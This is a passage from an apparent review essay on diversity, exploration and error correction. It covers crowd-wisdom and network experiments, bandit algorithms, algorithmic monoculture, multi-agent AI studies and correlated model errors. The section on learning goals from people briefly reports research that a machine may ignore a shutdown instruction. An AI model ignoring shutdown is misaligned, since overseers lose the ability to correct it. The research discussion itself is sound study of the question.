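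Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on whom to hire, because ten people probably wouldn't paint the same wall ten times, as ten copies of an algorithm would. Hong and Page had acknowledged that the top performers were identical only because the proof was simplified, and that in a more general version they would only be similar. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, dismisses most of her criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant. Her point about copies still seems a good reason not to apply the theorem directly to real teams, which leaves the simulation as the main support for the claim.

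The simulation arranges 2,000 possible solutions in a ring and gives each a random score between 0 and 100. Each solver has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moves forward by one of them whenever this leads to a higher score. When one solver gets stuck, the next takes over. With step lengths of up to 12, a group of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56, and a group of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group scored higher in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

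Thompson got the same result but attributed it to randomness. When she chose groups to be as diverse as possible, they did worse than typical random groups. Grim and colleagues attribute this to her measure of diversity, taken from Hong and Page, which treats the steps (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different. When they chose groups to cover as many step lengths as possible, those groups beat the random ones. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* also defends diversity as the explanation. On this view, variety helps when members add abilities the others lack, as Ben does for Anna.

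A more serious problem is that the simulation leaves little room for expertise. Because the scores are random, a solver who does well on one ring has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are the luckiest. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that in nearly half of cases the random group's members had all twelve step lengths between them, so they could try every one.

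When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring solutions similar scores, solvers who did well on one ring began to do well on others too. Once the scores were smooth enough, groups of the best individuals narrowly beat random groups (0.760 against 0.756 in one case). Random groups did better again when solvers could have a wider range of step lengths. In Reijula and Kuorikoski's modified version, ability mattered more for small groups with simple problems, while variety gave a slight advantage to larger groups with complex ones.

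These models support the modest claim that a group gets stuck only where all its members would get stuck. They leave out much of what makes mistakes hard to correct, because every solver recognises an improvement immediately and, as Romaniega stresses, all the solvers score solutions the same way.

### Guessing with and without other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answered factual questions such as how many murders the police had recorded in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for coming close. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average answer, everyone's answers, or neither.

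When the students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged and they became more confident, but the group's combined answer hardly improved. The true value also moved towards the edge of the group's range. To see whether this made the group worse at finding the truth, it helps to use an identity that always holds:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Here, collective error is the squared difference between the group's average guess and the truth. Average individual error is the average squared difference between each guess and the truth, and diversity is the average squared difference between each guess and the group's average.

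Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105, so the collective squared error is 25, which equals the average individual squared error of 650 minus a diversity of 625. After seeing each other's guesses, they change them to 101 and 109. The average is still 105 and the collective error still 25, but individual error has fallen to 41 and diversity to 16. Both people are now closer to the truth, but an official who saw only the range of their guesses would now rule out 100, which the earlier range included.

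Exchanging guesses therefore helps people who have to act on their own guesses, but it can mislead someone who takes those guesses for independent reports. Becker (2018) notes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that a later reanalysis of Lorenz and colleagues' data confirmed that individual error had fallen.

Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in 2017, with 1,360 people. They put some participants into online networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of neighbours, and others into networks where one person had far more neighbours than the rest. Participants guessed things like the number of sweets in a jar, saw the average of their neighbours' guesses, and revised their own twice. A control group revised its guesses without seeing anyone else's.

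In the equal networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, average individual error by 23%, and the error of the group's average by 10%. In the control group, individual error fell by only 3% and the group's average did not significantly improve. Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect such an improvement in the group's average.

The group's average improved because people whose first guesses were better tended to change them less. A standard model of social influence assumes that

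new guess = α × own guess + (1 − α) × neighbours' average

where α is the weight that people give to their own opinion. Suppose the truth is 100. One person guesses 100 and has an α of 0.9, and her only neighbour guesses 160 and has an α of 0.5. After one exchange their guesses are 106 and 130, so their average has improved from 130 to 118. If the person with the worse guess had been the more stubborn one, the average would have moved away from the truth.

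In the networks with one dominant person, the group's average did not reliably improve. The group's error fell by 43% when that person's first guess pulled the average towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the average away.

This seems to favour groups without a dominant member, but concentrated influence can also help. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in all. Concentrated influence tended to help when the first guesses had a long tail, with most low and a few very high.

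Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 100 and the tenth guesses 10,000. Their average is 1,090. If one person chosen at random gets a third of the influence and the rest is split equally among all ten, the group's answer will be 760 nine times out of ten, which is closer to the truth. But if the tenth person is chosen, the answer will be 4,060. Concentrating influence therefore usually makes the group more accurate, but occasionally makes it much less accurate. Almaatouq and colleagues mainly count how often it helps, and they acknowledge that a different measure of success could change the result. In this example, using the median guess instead of the average would give the correct answer without giving anyone extra influence.

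### Searching for a better solution

In these guessing tasks, people did not learn how close they had come until the end. In many other tasks, people get a score after each attempt and can copy whoever is doing best. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, gave people such a task and let them see their neighbours' scores. Members of a group tended to settle on similar solutions even when another was equally good. This does no harm at first, but it leaves the group with fewer starting points for further search.

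In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups of agents working on a hard problem with many local peaks, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Each agent copied its best neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change of its own. Closely connected groups improved faster at first, but sparsely connected groups eventually found better solutions because they kept different approaches going for longer.

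Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this idea with people in 256 online experiments, reported in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). Groups of 16 searched a map for hidden oil over 15 rounds, and each player could see the results of three others. Networks that spread information quickly did better, contrary to the simulation, even though Mason and Watts had designed the problem to favour slower ones.

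In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) found the opposite in a data science competition. Groups with slower communication did better in every trial, by both their average solution and their best one.

The difficulty of the problem probably explains some of this disagreement. If there is only one peak, everyone should hear about progress towards it as soon as possible. But if there are many, the first good solution people hear about may keep them from finding a better one. In further experiments, Mason, Jones and Goldstone found that well-connected networks did better on problems that needed little exploration, while more clustered ones did better on problems that needed a lot.

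The length of the task matters too. The closely connected agents in Lazer and Friedman's simulation were ahead early on, so with many more rounds, Mason and Watts's slower groups might have overtaken the faster ones. People also give up more by copying in some tasks than in others. Lazer and Friedman's agents always copied a better neighbour, but people may not if copying uses up a turn or if they hope to find something better themselves. Their group can then keep its variety even when everyone is well informed. These explanations are plausible, but none of the experiments varied all three conditions at once.

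It also matters whether people copy one another's solutions or work on them together. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) presents a more recent model in which slow networks do better when agents mostly copy, and well-connected ones do better when agents combine their different perspectives to find solutions they would otherwise miss. The results suggest that a well-connected group should collaborate first and copy later, which researchers could test with people.

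The best network may also differ between stages of the same problem. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) studied groups of 16 that had to gather information and work out what it meant. In densely clustered networks, where a person's contacts were also in contact with one another, people gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. A hospital investigating a series of deaths might therefore have its doctors pool the records but write down their explanations separately before discussing them.

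Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd's 2016 experiment is the closest to the full claim about lost alternatives. Participants combined ingredients to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. They could make progress along either of two separate paths, but the best remedies combined discoveries from both. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was most successful, and their solutions became much less varied. Partly connected groups of the same size kept more varied solutions, and some developed complex remedies that no fully connected group reached.

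In this experiment, copying led people to lose an approach they would have needed later. However, Derex and Boyd designed the task so that the best solutions required both paths. If one path had been a dead end, the partly connected groups would have wasted much of their time on it.

### Paying people to try things

Rewards can reduce exploration even when people have nobody to copy. In a laboratory experiment published in 2013, Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso had participants run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe and price. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked fairly well, but participants could find a better one by experimenting with the location.

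One group of participants received a fixed wage, and a second received half of the profits from all 20 rounds. A third received half of the profits from only the last ten, so early failures did not reduce their pay. The third group explored the most. In the final round, about 80% of its members used the best location, compared with about 60% of the fixed-wage group and 40% of the group paid from all 20 rounds. In other versions of the experiment, the threat of dismissal for poor early results discouraged exploration, and a payment on dismissal partly offset this.

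In this task, rewarding profit from the start led people to keep a worse method. But the most successful group was also paid only for profit, and at the same rate. People who are strongly rewarded on a single measure can therefore still correct a poor method if they have time to fail first. Institutions often don't give them that time, for instance when they judge a new head teacher on her first year's results. Ederer and Manso's participants knew exactly when their results would begin to count, but people in real jobs may not believe a promise that early failures will be forgiven.

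*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that groups make worse decisions when each member is rewarded for individual success, because members conform more. The earlier example with guesses of 80 and 130 shows why they might. Each person gets closer to the truth by moving towards the other's guess, but their average doesn't improve, and an observer loses the benefit of two independent opinions.

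### How far the results apply to a society

Most of these experiments end before the fourth step of the chain, because the experimenter scores the group's answer but doesn't then change the problem to see how quickly the group adapts. An exception is a 2019 online experiment by Wataru Toyokawa, Andrew Whalen and Kevin Laland. Its 699 participants repeatedly chose between three options with uncertain payoffs and could see what others in their group were choosing. Partway through, one of the poor options became the best. People copied more when the task was harder, and more still in larger groups, so large groups with a hard task were the most likely to herd on a bad option.

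Even there, anyone could still try an unpopular option in the next round. A city that has closed every clinic with evening appointments would have to find staff and premises before it could try offering them again. The experiments are therefore better evidence on whether people notice a better alternative than on whether they can still adopt one.

The larger limitation is that the experimenter decides what counts as a good answer. Suppose two engineers, Anna and Ben, want different things from an engine: Anna wants power and Ben wants to save fuel. Anna changes design C into D because she thinks D is better, and Ben changes it back because he thinks D is worse. The theorem does not apply here, because they have no common score to improve. Romaniega notes that standard political philosophy does not assume that people share such a score. This is a strong reason not to treat the theorem as a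 proof that diverse societies govern themselves better.

When there is no known right answer, researchers can measure whether people agree but cannot easily tell whether they are mistaken. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Watts partly got around this problem with an online music market for more than 14,000 people. They divided many of the visitors into eight separate "worlds" with the same songs, where visitors could see how often others in their own world had downloaded each one. Different songs became hits in different worlds, so a song's success in any one world depended partly on who happened to choose first. Someone who could see only one world would have found it much harder to tell whether a song had succeeded by luck.

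## Simulations of learning systems: which errors they correct

A program that learns only from its own results can mistake early luck for merit, as a visitor to one world of the music market can. Computer scientists study this difficulty with the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines that look identical but pay out differently.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a program that chooses one of several options in each round and collects a reward, which varies randomly around an unknown average. The program observes only the reward of the option it chose, so it has to divide its rounds between exploration (trying options to estimate their averages) and exploitation (choosing the option with the best estimate so far). The original application was medical trials, in which doctors want to learn which drug works better while giving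 the worse one to as few patients as possible.

### Why a good learner tries options that look worse

Suppose one drug cures 60% of patients and another cures 40%, and a doctor who doesn't know this tries each on one patient. There is a 16% chance that the better drug fails and the worse one works (0.4 × 0.4). If the doctor is greedy and always uses the drug with the higher cure rate so far, she will then never try the better drug again. Its cure rate stays at zero, while the worse drug's rate can never fall to zero after its first cure. Over the next 1,000 patients she will cure about 200 fewer people than she could have, and nothing in her records will look wrong. Computer scientists call this shortfall regret.

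Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved the first general results on such failures, which can happen even if greedy choosers begin with many trials of each option. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, modelled users who each make a few choices and share their results with everyone who comes after them. These users have a reason to experiment early, since it can improve their own later results. But however many choices each user gets, the group still has some chance of giving up on the better option for good.

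The standard remedy is an upper-confidence-bound rule, which scores each option by how good it might plausibly be. In the version in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score is

average result + √(2 ln(T²/δ) / N)

where N is the number of times the program has tried the option, T is the total number of rounds, and δ is a small chance of error that the designer accepts. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as N grows.

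Suppose a health office will make 1,000 choices between two booking methods, and sets δ at 0.1. Method A has averaged 5 points over 100 trials, and method B has averaged 3 points over four. Chance typically moves each result by about a point. A's score is 5.57 and B's is 5.84, so the office tries B again. If the result is another 3, B's score falls to 5.54 and the office goes back to A. If the averages stay the same, the office will use B only seven times in all 1,000 choices.

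A good learner with one fixed objective therefore keeps some variety on purpose, because trying options that look weak helps it reach that objective. This variety requires little sacrifice, but it doesn't last. The rule treats each option's average as fixed, so the office tries B less and less as evidence against B builds up. If conditions could later shift in B's favour, the office would need a different rule, such as one that gives less weight to old results.

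Today's AI agents do not always explore in this way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had language models send jobs to either of two simulated servers. One server had failed and then recovered, but a delayed report still listed it as unavailable. In controlled tests of two models, the agents never sent a job to the recovered server in 1,152 decisions when the instructions did not mention that it could recover. When the researchers added 69 words saying that it could, and dated each server's figures separately in the report, 58% of one model's agents and 99% of the other's tried it. The agents had no reason to explore until they knew that an old result might be out of date, and even then hardly any did when the report was shorter.

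An ordinary bandit rule also doesn't use the options' names, whereas a language model processes both names and descriptions, and *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that this biases its exploration. The bias could help where the descriptions are informative, but a promising option with a dull name might never be tried.

### Interviewing applicants about whom little is known

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared a large American company's recruiters with two programs, using 88,666 applications for professional jobs. A conventional program chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An exploring program used an upper-confidence-bound rule, which added a bonus for applicants whose chances were uncertain.

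| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional program | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

The exploring program chose more black and Hispanic applicants because its predictions about them were less certain, as the company had less data on people like them. Its hiring rate was about five percentage points lower than the conventional program's, possibly because it was learning about unfamiliar applicants. In an extension, Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' quality over time and found that exploring programs learned about the changes more effectively.

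Neither program chose any real interviewees, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how applicants the recruiters had rejected would have done, using the results of similar applicants the recruiters had interviewed. Two other methods of comparison also favoured the programs over the recruiters, which makes the result more convincing.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search deliberately retains options that bandit rules would gradually abandon because they keep losing. The designer divides possible solutions into types, and the program stores the best one it has found of each type. It compares a new solution only with the stored one of the same type and keeps the better of the two. A city using this method would keep its best clinic with short appointments and its best with long ones, even if all the long-appointment clinics had lower scores.

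Antoine Cully and colleagues used this method in 2015 to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. In simulation, their program stored about 13,000 gaits, which differed in how much of the time each leg touched the ground. When the researchers damaged one of the robot's legs, the robot tried promising gaits from the store and usually found a working one in less than two minutes. Many of these gaits would have been pointless for an undamaged robot, so a program that kept only the fastest would have discarded them.

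This is a rare direct test of the last step of the chain: something went wrong, and the robot recovered because it still had alternatives. But storing a gait on a computer costs almost nothing, while a city has to pay to keep a clinic open. The designers also had to decide in advance which differences between gaits to preserve, so the store might not have contained the right gait if the robot had needed one that differed in some other way.

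### One shared algorithm or several

Each program described so far made all the choices itself. In hiring and lending, many firms make similar decisions, and they can share an algorithm (a monoculture) or use independent ones (a polyculture). Critics of monoculture usually compare it to planting a single crop, which does well until an unexpected disease arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even if nothing unexpected happens.

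In their model, two firms take turns in a random order to hire one person each. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and a shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one of the ranking models they discuss, the two people hired have an average total value of 12.41 if the firms rank candidates independently, but 12.36 if both use the more accurate algorithm. When the shared algorithm underrates the best candidate, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake, whereas an independent ranking might still favour her. Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

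The loss in this example is under half a percent, and later work suggests that it is limited in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets like the one it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly if firms choose strategically instead of naively following the shared ranking, for example by not all pursuing the same people.

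### Separate pools of information

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against most objections but take one about exploration seriously. They model people who arrive one at a time and greedily choose between two options. In the monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results, while in the polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results and a few early ones shared by everyone. They ask whether an observer with all the records could eventually identify the better option.

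Let *p* be the chance that one group settles permanently on the worse option, given the early results. In the monoculture, the observer fails with probability *p* in the long run. With *k* separate groups, all of them settle on the worse option with probability *p*ᵏ. If the groups split between the two options, the records keep gaining data about both, and the observer can tell which is better. If *p* is 10%, having three groups reduces the chance of failure to 0.1%. But if the shared early results were so misleading that *p* was 90%, all three groups would still settle on the worse option 73% of the time.

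Separating the groups helps only if someone compares them and passes on what they learn, and it does not improve the average choice. The same was true of the ten bakers who each tried a different method.

A single shared system could also explore deliberately, using an upper-confidence-bound rule. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users would accept this, since nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse to help future customers, but they point out that Google and Netflix already experiment with what they show people. If users' tastes differ enough, or a few users like taking risks, their choices may provide enough exploration without anyone planning it.

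#### Combining all the sources

Hiring differs from choosing a product because two firms can't employ the same person at once, so even firms with identical rankings have to try many different candidates. To see whether this removes the problem, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds. In each round, each firm in turn hired the available candidate it ranked highest, and then every firm learned how all the hires had performed. Each firm started with five earlier results for every candidate, which were the same for all firms in the monoculture but separate for each firm in the polyculture.

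The polyculture had lower regret than the monoculture for every number of firms tested. With the polyculture, an observer with all the records also made fewer mistakes about who the best candidates were. A third arrangement, in which one shared system combined the early results from all the separate firms, had the lowest regret. The observer made about as many mistakes under this arrangement as under the polyculture.

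These results mostly reflect the amount of information, not variety. Ten firms with their own sources start with 50 results per candidate between them, against five for ten firms that share one source. The combined system has no differences of opinion, and it does best because it uses all 50 results in every decision. The argument for separate groups of greedy choosers is different, because the separation itself leads people to produce information that a single group would not.

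Combining everything the hiring managers know may be impractical, however. The algorithm's designer would need every manager's opinion of every candidate, which could defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. If one firm uses a personality test and another looks at social media, collecting both for every candidate might cost more than it is worth. Some of the managers' knowledge may also be impossible to write down, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make this less of a problem.

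Training several models on one dataset is a cheaper substitute, but it corrects only some errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish mistakes caused by chance in training from those caused by the data. Training again can correct the first kind. But suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody like her, and then every model trained on it may reject her. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a dataset of about 4,600 people, however many models were trained.

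Competition may correct some of these mistakes. If every firm uses the same hiring algorithm, a new firm that finds information the algorithm ignores can hire good people the others overlook. Hedden and Raghavan infer that a monoculture can last only if it is accurate enough to leave newcomers little to gain. This is a good argument where firms can enter freely and profit from noticing the mistake. But a tax office has no competitors to correct it, and even in an open market, nobody earns more by correcting an error that costs the firms nothing.

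### When separate agents share a resource

Separate decision-makers can also interfere with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent that served all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for separate agents that could exchange messages and 7% for separate agents that could not. The single agent also did better at scheduling a clinic's urgent patients, merging changes to shared software and arranging group orders and bookings.

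Part of the problem was that agents left the work to one another. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% for another Claude model. In the group orders and bookings, messages also arrived too late. One user always made a special request, and in at least 94% of cases someone sent it to the agent that placed the final order. But that agent could see the request when it placed the order only 47–67% of the time, depending on the model.

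Paliskara and colleagues could often close the gap between the teams and the single agent without merging the agents. They told the clinic's agents to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from relatives, and to finish each booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from about 70% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Teams in the software setting also overtook the single agent once every agent was told the order of priority and which change to drop.

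This is good evidence that separate agents need rules for sharing, but not much evidence about variety in methods. The agents in a team all ran the same model and differed mainly in whom they served. Each trial also ended before the agents could learn from it, so the experiment could not show which arrangement would better correct a mistake over time.

Identical agents can waste a shared resource by all making the same choice. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, nine agents running the same model learned that a server had recovered, and all nine chose it. That server could handle only six jobs, and the other server, which could have handled two, stood idle. The researchers then gave each agent a different number without saying what it was for. In the two models they tested this way, the agents spread out between the servers and completed more jobs.

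### Exploration does not question the reward

Exploration corrects errors of method, and the reward that the designer supplies determines what counts as an error. In *Hiring as Exploration*, the reward was whether the company offered an applicant a job and the applicant accepted. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had ratings of their performance at work. Li and colleagues cite a study of elite firms in which recruiters favoured applicants who shared their hobbies, such as squash. If the company's final interviewers did the same, an exploring program would search a wider range of applicants than the recruiters had, but would still favour those who shared the interviewers' hobbies.

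More exploration would not help, because the same interviewers would score every trial. The company could discover the error by checking how its employees performed years later, or by hiring a few people the interviewers had rejected.

### When predictions change what happens

The basic bandit problem also assumes that the program's predictions don't affect the rewards. But predictions about people can change what those people do. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* and worked out what happens when a system keeps learning from data that its predictions have influenced.

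For example, a bank might charge higher interest when it expects more borrowers to default, and the higher charges might cause more of them to default. Suppose that, in percentage points,

actual default rate = 5 + 0.4 × predicted default rate

If the bank predicts a default rate of 5%, the actual rate is 7%. It retrains its model, predicts 7% and charges more, and the actual rate rises to 7.8%. After several more rounds, the predicted and actual rates agree at about 8.3%. The model now looks perfectly accurate, although two-fifths of the defaults happen because of the charges the bank set using the model's predictions.

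Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, repeated retraining settles at a stable point like this one if people respond weakly enough to the predictions. They also showed that this point may not be the best one, even for the bank. Retraining can't reveal this, because the bank only sees borrowers who pay its own rates. It could find out by charging some randomly chosen borrowers less, or by looking at a rival with lower rates, but there would be no such rival if every bank used the same model.

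### Learning the goal from people

Some researchers have tried to build systems that can also correct their own goals. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed that a machine should start out uncertain about what people want and treat people's behaviour as evidence of it. The following year, they explained why such a machine might let someone switch it off.

Suppose a machine has a plan that is equally likely to gain its owner 40 points or lose her 60, and only she knows which. Acting at once would lose her 10 points on average, and doing nothing would leave her at 0. If the machine proposes the plan and lets her stop it, she gains 20 on average, because she allows the good plan and stops the bad one. A machine that was certain the plan was good would expect to gain nothing by asking. The benefit also depends on her judgement. If she made the wrong decision 40%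 of the time, asking would be worth (0.5 × 0.6 × 40) − (0.5 × 0.4 × 60) = 0, no better than doing nothing.

This approach can correct a mistake in the machine's goal that the owner would recognise, but not a mistake in her own values, since it takes them as the standard. The machine can learn only goals that its designers allowed for. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that such a machine may ignore an instruction to shut down if its starting assumptions leave out the true goal.

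Developers already train language models partly on people's ratings of answers, usually by training a second model to predict the ratings. The predicted rating is another proxy, and like other proxies it can fail when a system is strongly optimised for it. It also combines the ratings of people who disagree. If 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a system that maximises a single predicted rating may give everyone short answers. To keep both kinds of answer, the system would have to learn which people prefer each.

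### Policies designed in simulation

In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues simulated workers with different skills who gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while a planning program set their income tax rates. Both the workers and the planner learned by trial and error. In the first version, from 2020, the planner improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over a well-known tax formula, even though some workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

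The planner could adapt to this gaming because it could rerun its economy a vast number of times, which no government can do. The researchers also had to choose its objective. In one version they multiplied equality by productivity, which gave no direct weight to the workers' effort. In another they added up the workers' well-being, which counted that effort directly. The best tax depends on which objective is chosen, and simulated experience could not settle that choice.

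In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), players with unequal funds decided how much to put into a shared investment, and a rule divided the proceeds. Raphael Koster and colleagues trained a program to find the rule that would win the most votes, using simulated players modelled on real ones. The program's rule paid people according to how much they contributed relative to what they had, and in later votes real players preferred it to several standard rules, including equal shares. Votes are a better guide to people's aims than a formula written by researchers, but a program that maximises votes may find a rule that pleases the majority at a minority's expense.

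In a 2025 follow-up, Koster and colleagues had a program manage a shared fund that survived only if players returned some of what they received. The program learned to give more generously when the fund was large and to temporarily cut off players who gave little back. The researchers studied its behaviour and wrote a similar rule that they could explain to players. Players preferred this rule to the program's own. Explaining a rule helps to correct errors, because people can object to it only if they know what it is.

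In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues replaced the simple workers of earlier simulations with language models. They gave the models profiles based on American census data and had another language model propose tax rates. This makes the simulated people more lifelike, but a population played by one language model may be much more uniform than a real one. A tax could then work well in every simulation and still work badly for the people whom the model imitates poorly.

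## What is observed where many people use the same AI systems

People who consult the same language model could become more alike in their wording, their ideas and their mistakes. Suppose a hundred doctors ask one AI system about their patients. They may begin to phrase their notes alike, consider the same few diagnoses, or miss the same illness. Similar phrasing does little harm by itself. But if the doctors have similar ideas, they have fewer alternatives when a treatment fails, and if they make the same mistake, a patient gains little from a second opinion.

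### How people and a model could convince each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a population could lock in a false belief, so that it becomes dominant and very hard to change. People learn from a model's answers, and developers train the next model on what people write. Suppose a man sees a crack in a bridge and tells a model that the bridge is unsafe. If a later version tells him that the bridge is reportedly unsafe, he may mistake his own report for independent confirmation and become surer, counting the same evidence twice. When he repeats his claim more confidently, the next version may pass his confidence on to other users.

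Their mathematical version has N agents, one AI and N − 1 people. Each agent repeatedly measures the same unknown quantity with some random error, and the people exchange views only with the AI. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means counting the other's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.

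Take 101 agents, with both weights at 0.2. One unit of confidence from the AI adds 0.2 units to each person's confidence. The AI then adds a fifth of that, or 0.04 units, for each of the 100 people, which makes 4 units in all. One unit has come back as four, and after another round trip it will have become 16. New measurements arrive too slowly to outweigh this. With both weights at 0.05, only a quarter of a unit comes back, so the echoes die away and new measurements eventually bring everyone to the truth. The group fails to reach the truth when

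(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 101 agents, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1.

This formula may overstate how vulnerable large populations are, because people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues note. If the AI averages its users' views instead of adding them up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. The condition would then hold only if people gave the AI's answers more than their stated weight.

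The theorem also doesn't specify how wrong the group will be. The group's belief stays close to the average of its earliest measurements. If 100 people's errors are independent, that average will typically be about a tenth as far from the truth as a single measurement. The greater danger is that everyone's early evidence is wrong in the same way, or that the facts change after the group has stopped responding to new evidence.

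Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with a small language model, which played 100 people with opinions on a disputed question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an expert whose views were secretly a combination of theirs. On all four questions tested, the group's opinions ended up close together near one extreme. This shows that the loop can produce agreement without an outside source of knowledge. However, the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence, so little can be concluded about how real people would respond.

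### What real chat logs contain

Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. They measured the diversity of concepts in people's own messages by how closely related the concepts were, concentrating on moral, political and religious ones. The diversity of these concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. When they included all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

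They then looked at three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. By their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at each date. A sudden change is better evidence than a gradual one, because most other influences on what people write about change slowly. The result was weaker when they followed heavy users individually. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

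Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They suggest diversity may have risen in some cases because people found more uses for the models. The topics people raise with a chatbot also reflect their beliefs only indirectly, and the study did not test whether any of those beliefs were false.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Someone who distrusts one model can ask another, but this helps only if the second tends to be wrong about different things. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the errors of two models correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that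 range comes from other research, not from these questions.

Some of this correlation would appear even between faultless forecasters. Two people who give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads cannot do any better, but their errors, measured this way, correlate perfectly. The models are also old (GPT-4o, a version of Claude Sonnet, and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and all three were much less accurate than the Metaculus community.

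Newer models still make similar forecasts, with exceptions. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models on 113 questions and found that GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 differed more. They then searched for the best team of five forecasts, using a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving Grok out of the best team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points.

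A simple formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra opinions. If *k* judges' errors correlate at *r*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this to nine AI models that graded the same items. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent judges with the same accuracy would have been expected to fail together less than once. Numerical estimates have a similar problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of 15 small models correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. On three of its four sets of questions, averaging the models' answers hardly reduced their bias at all.

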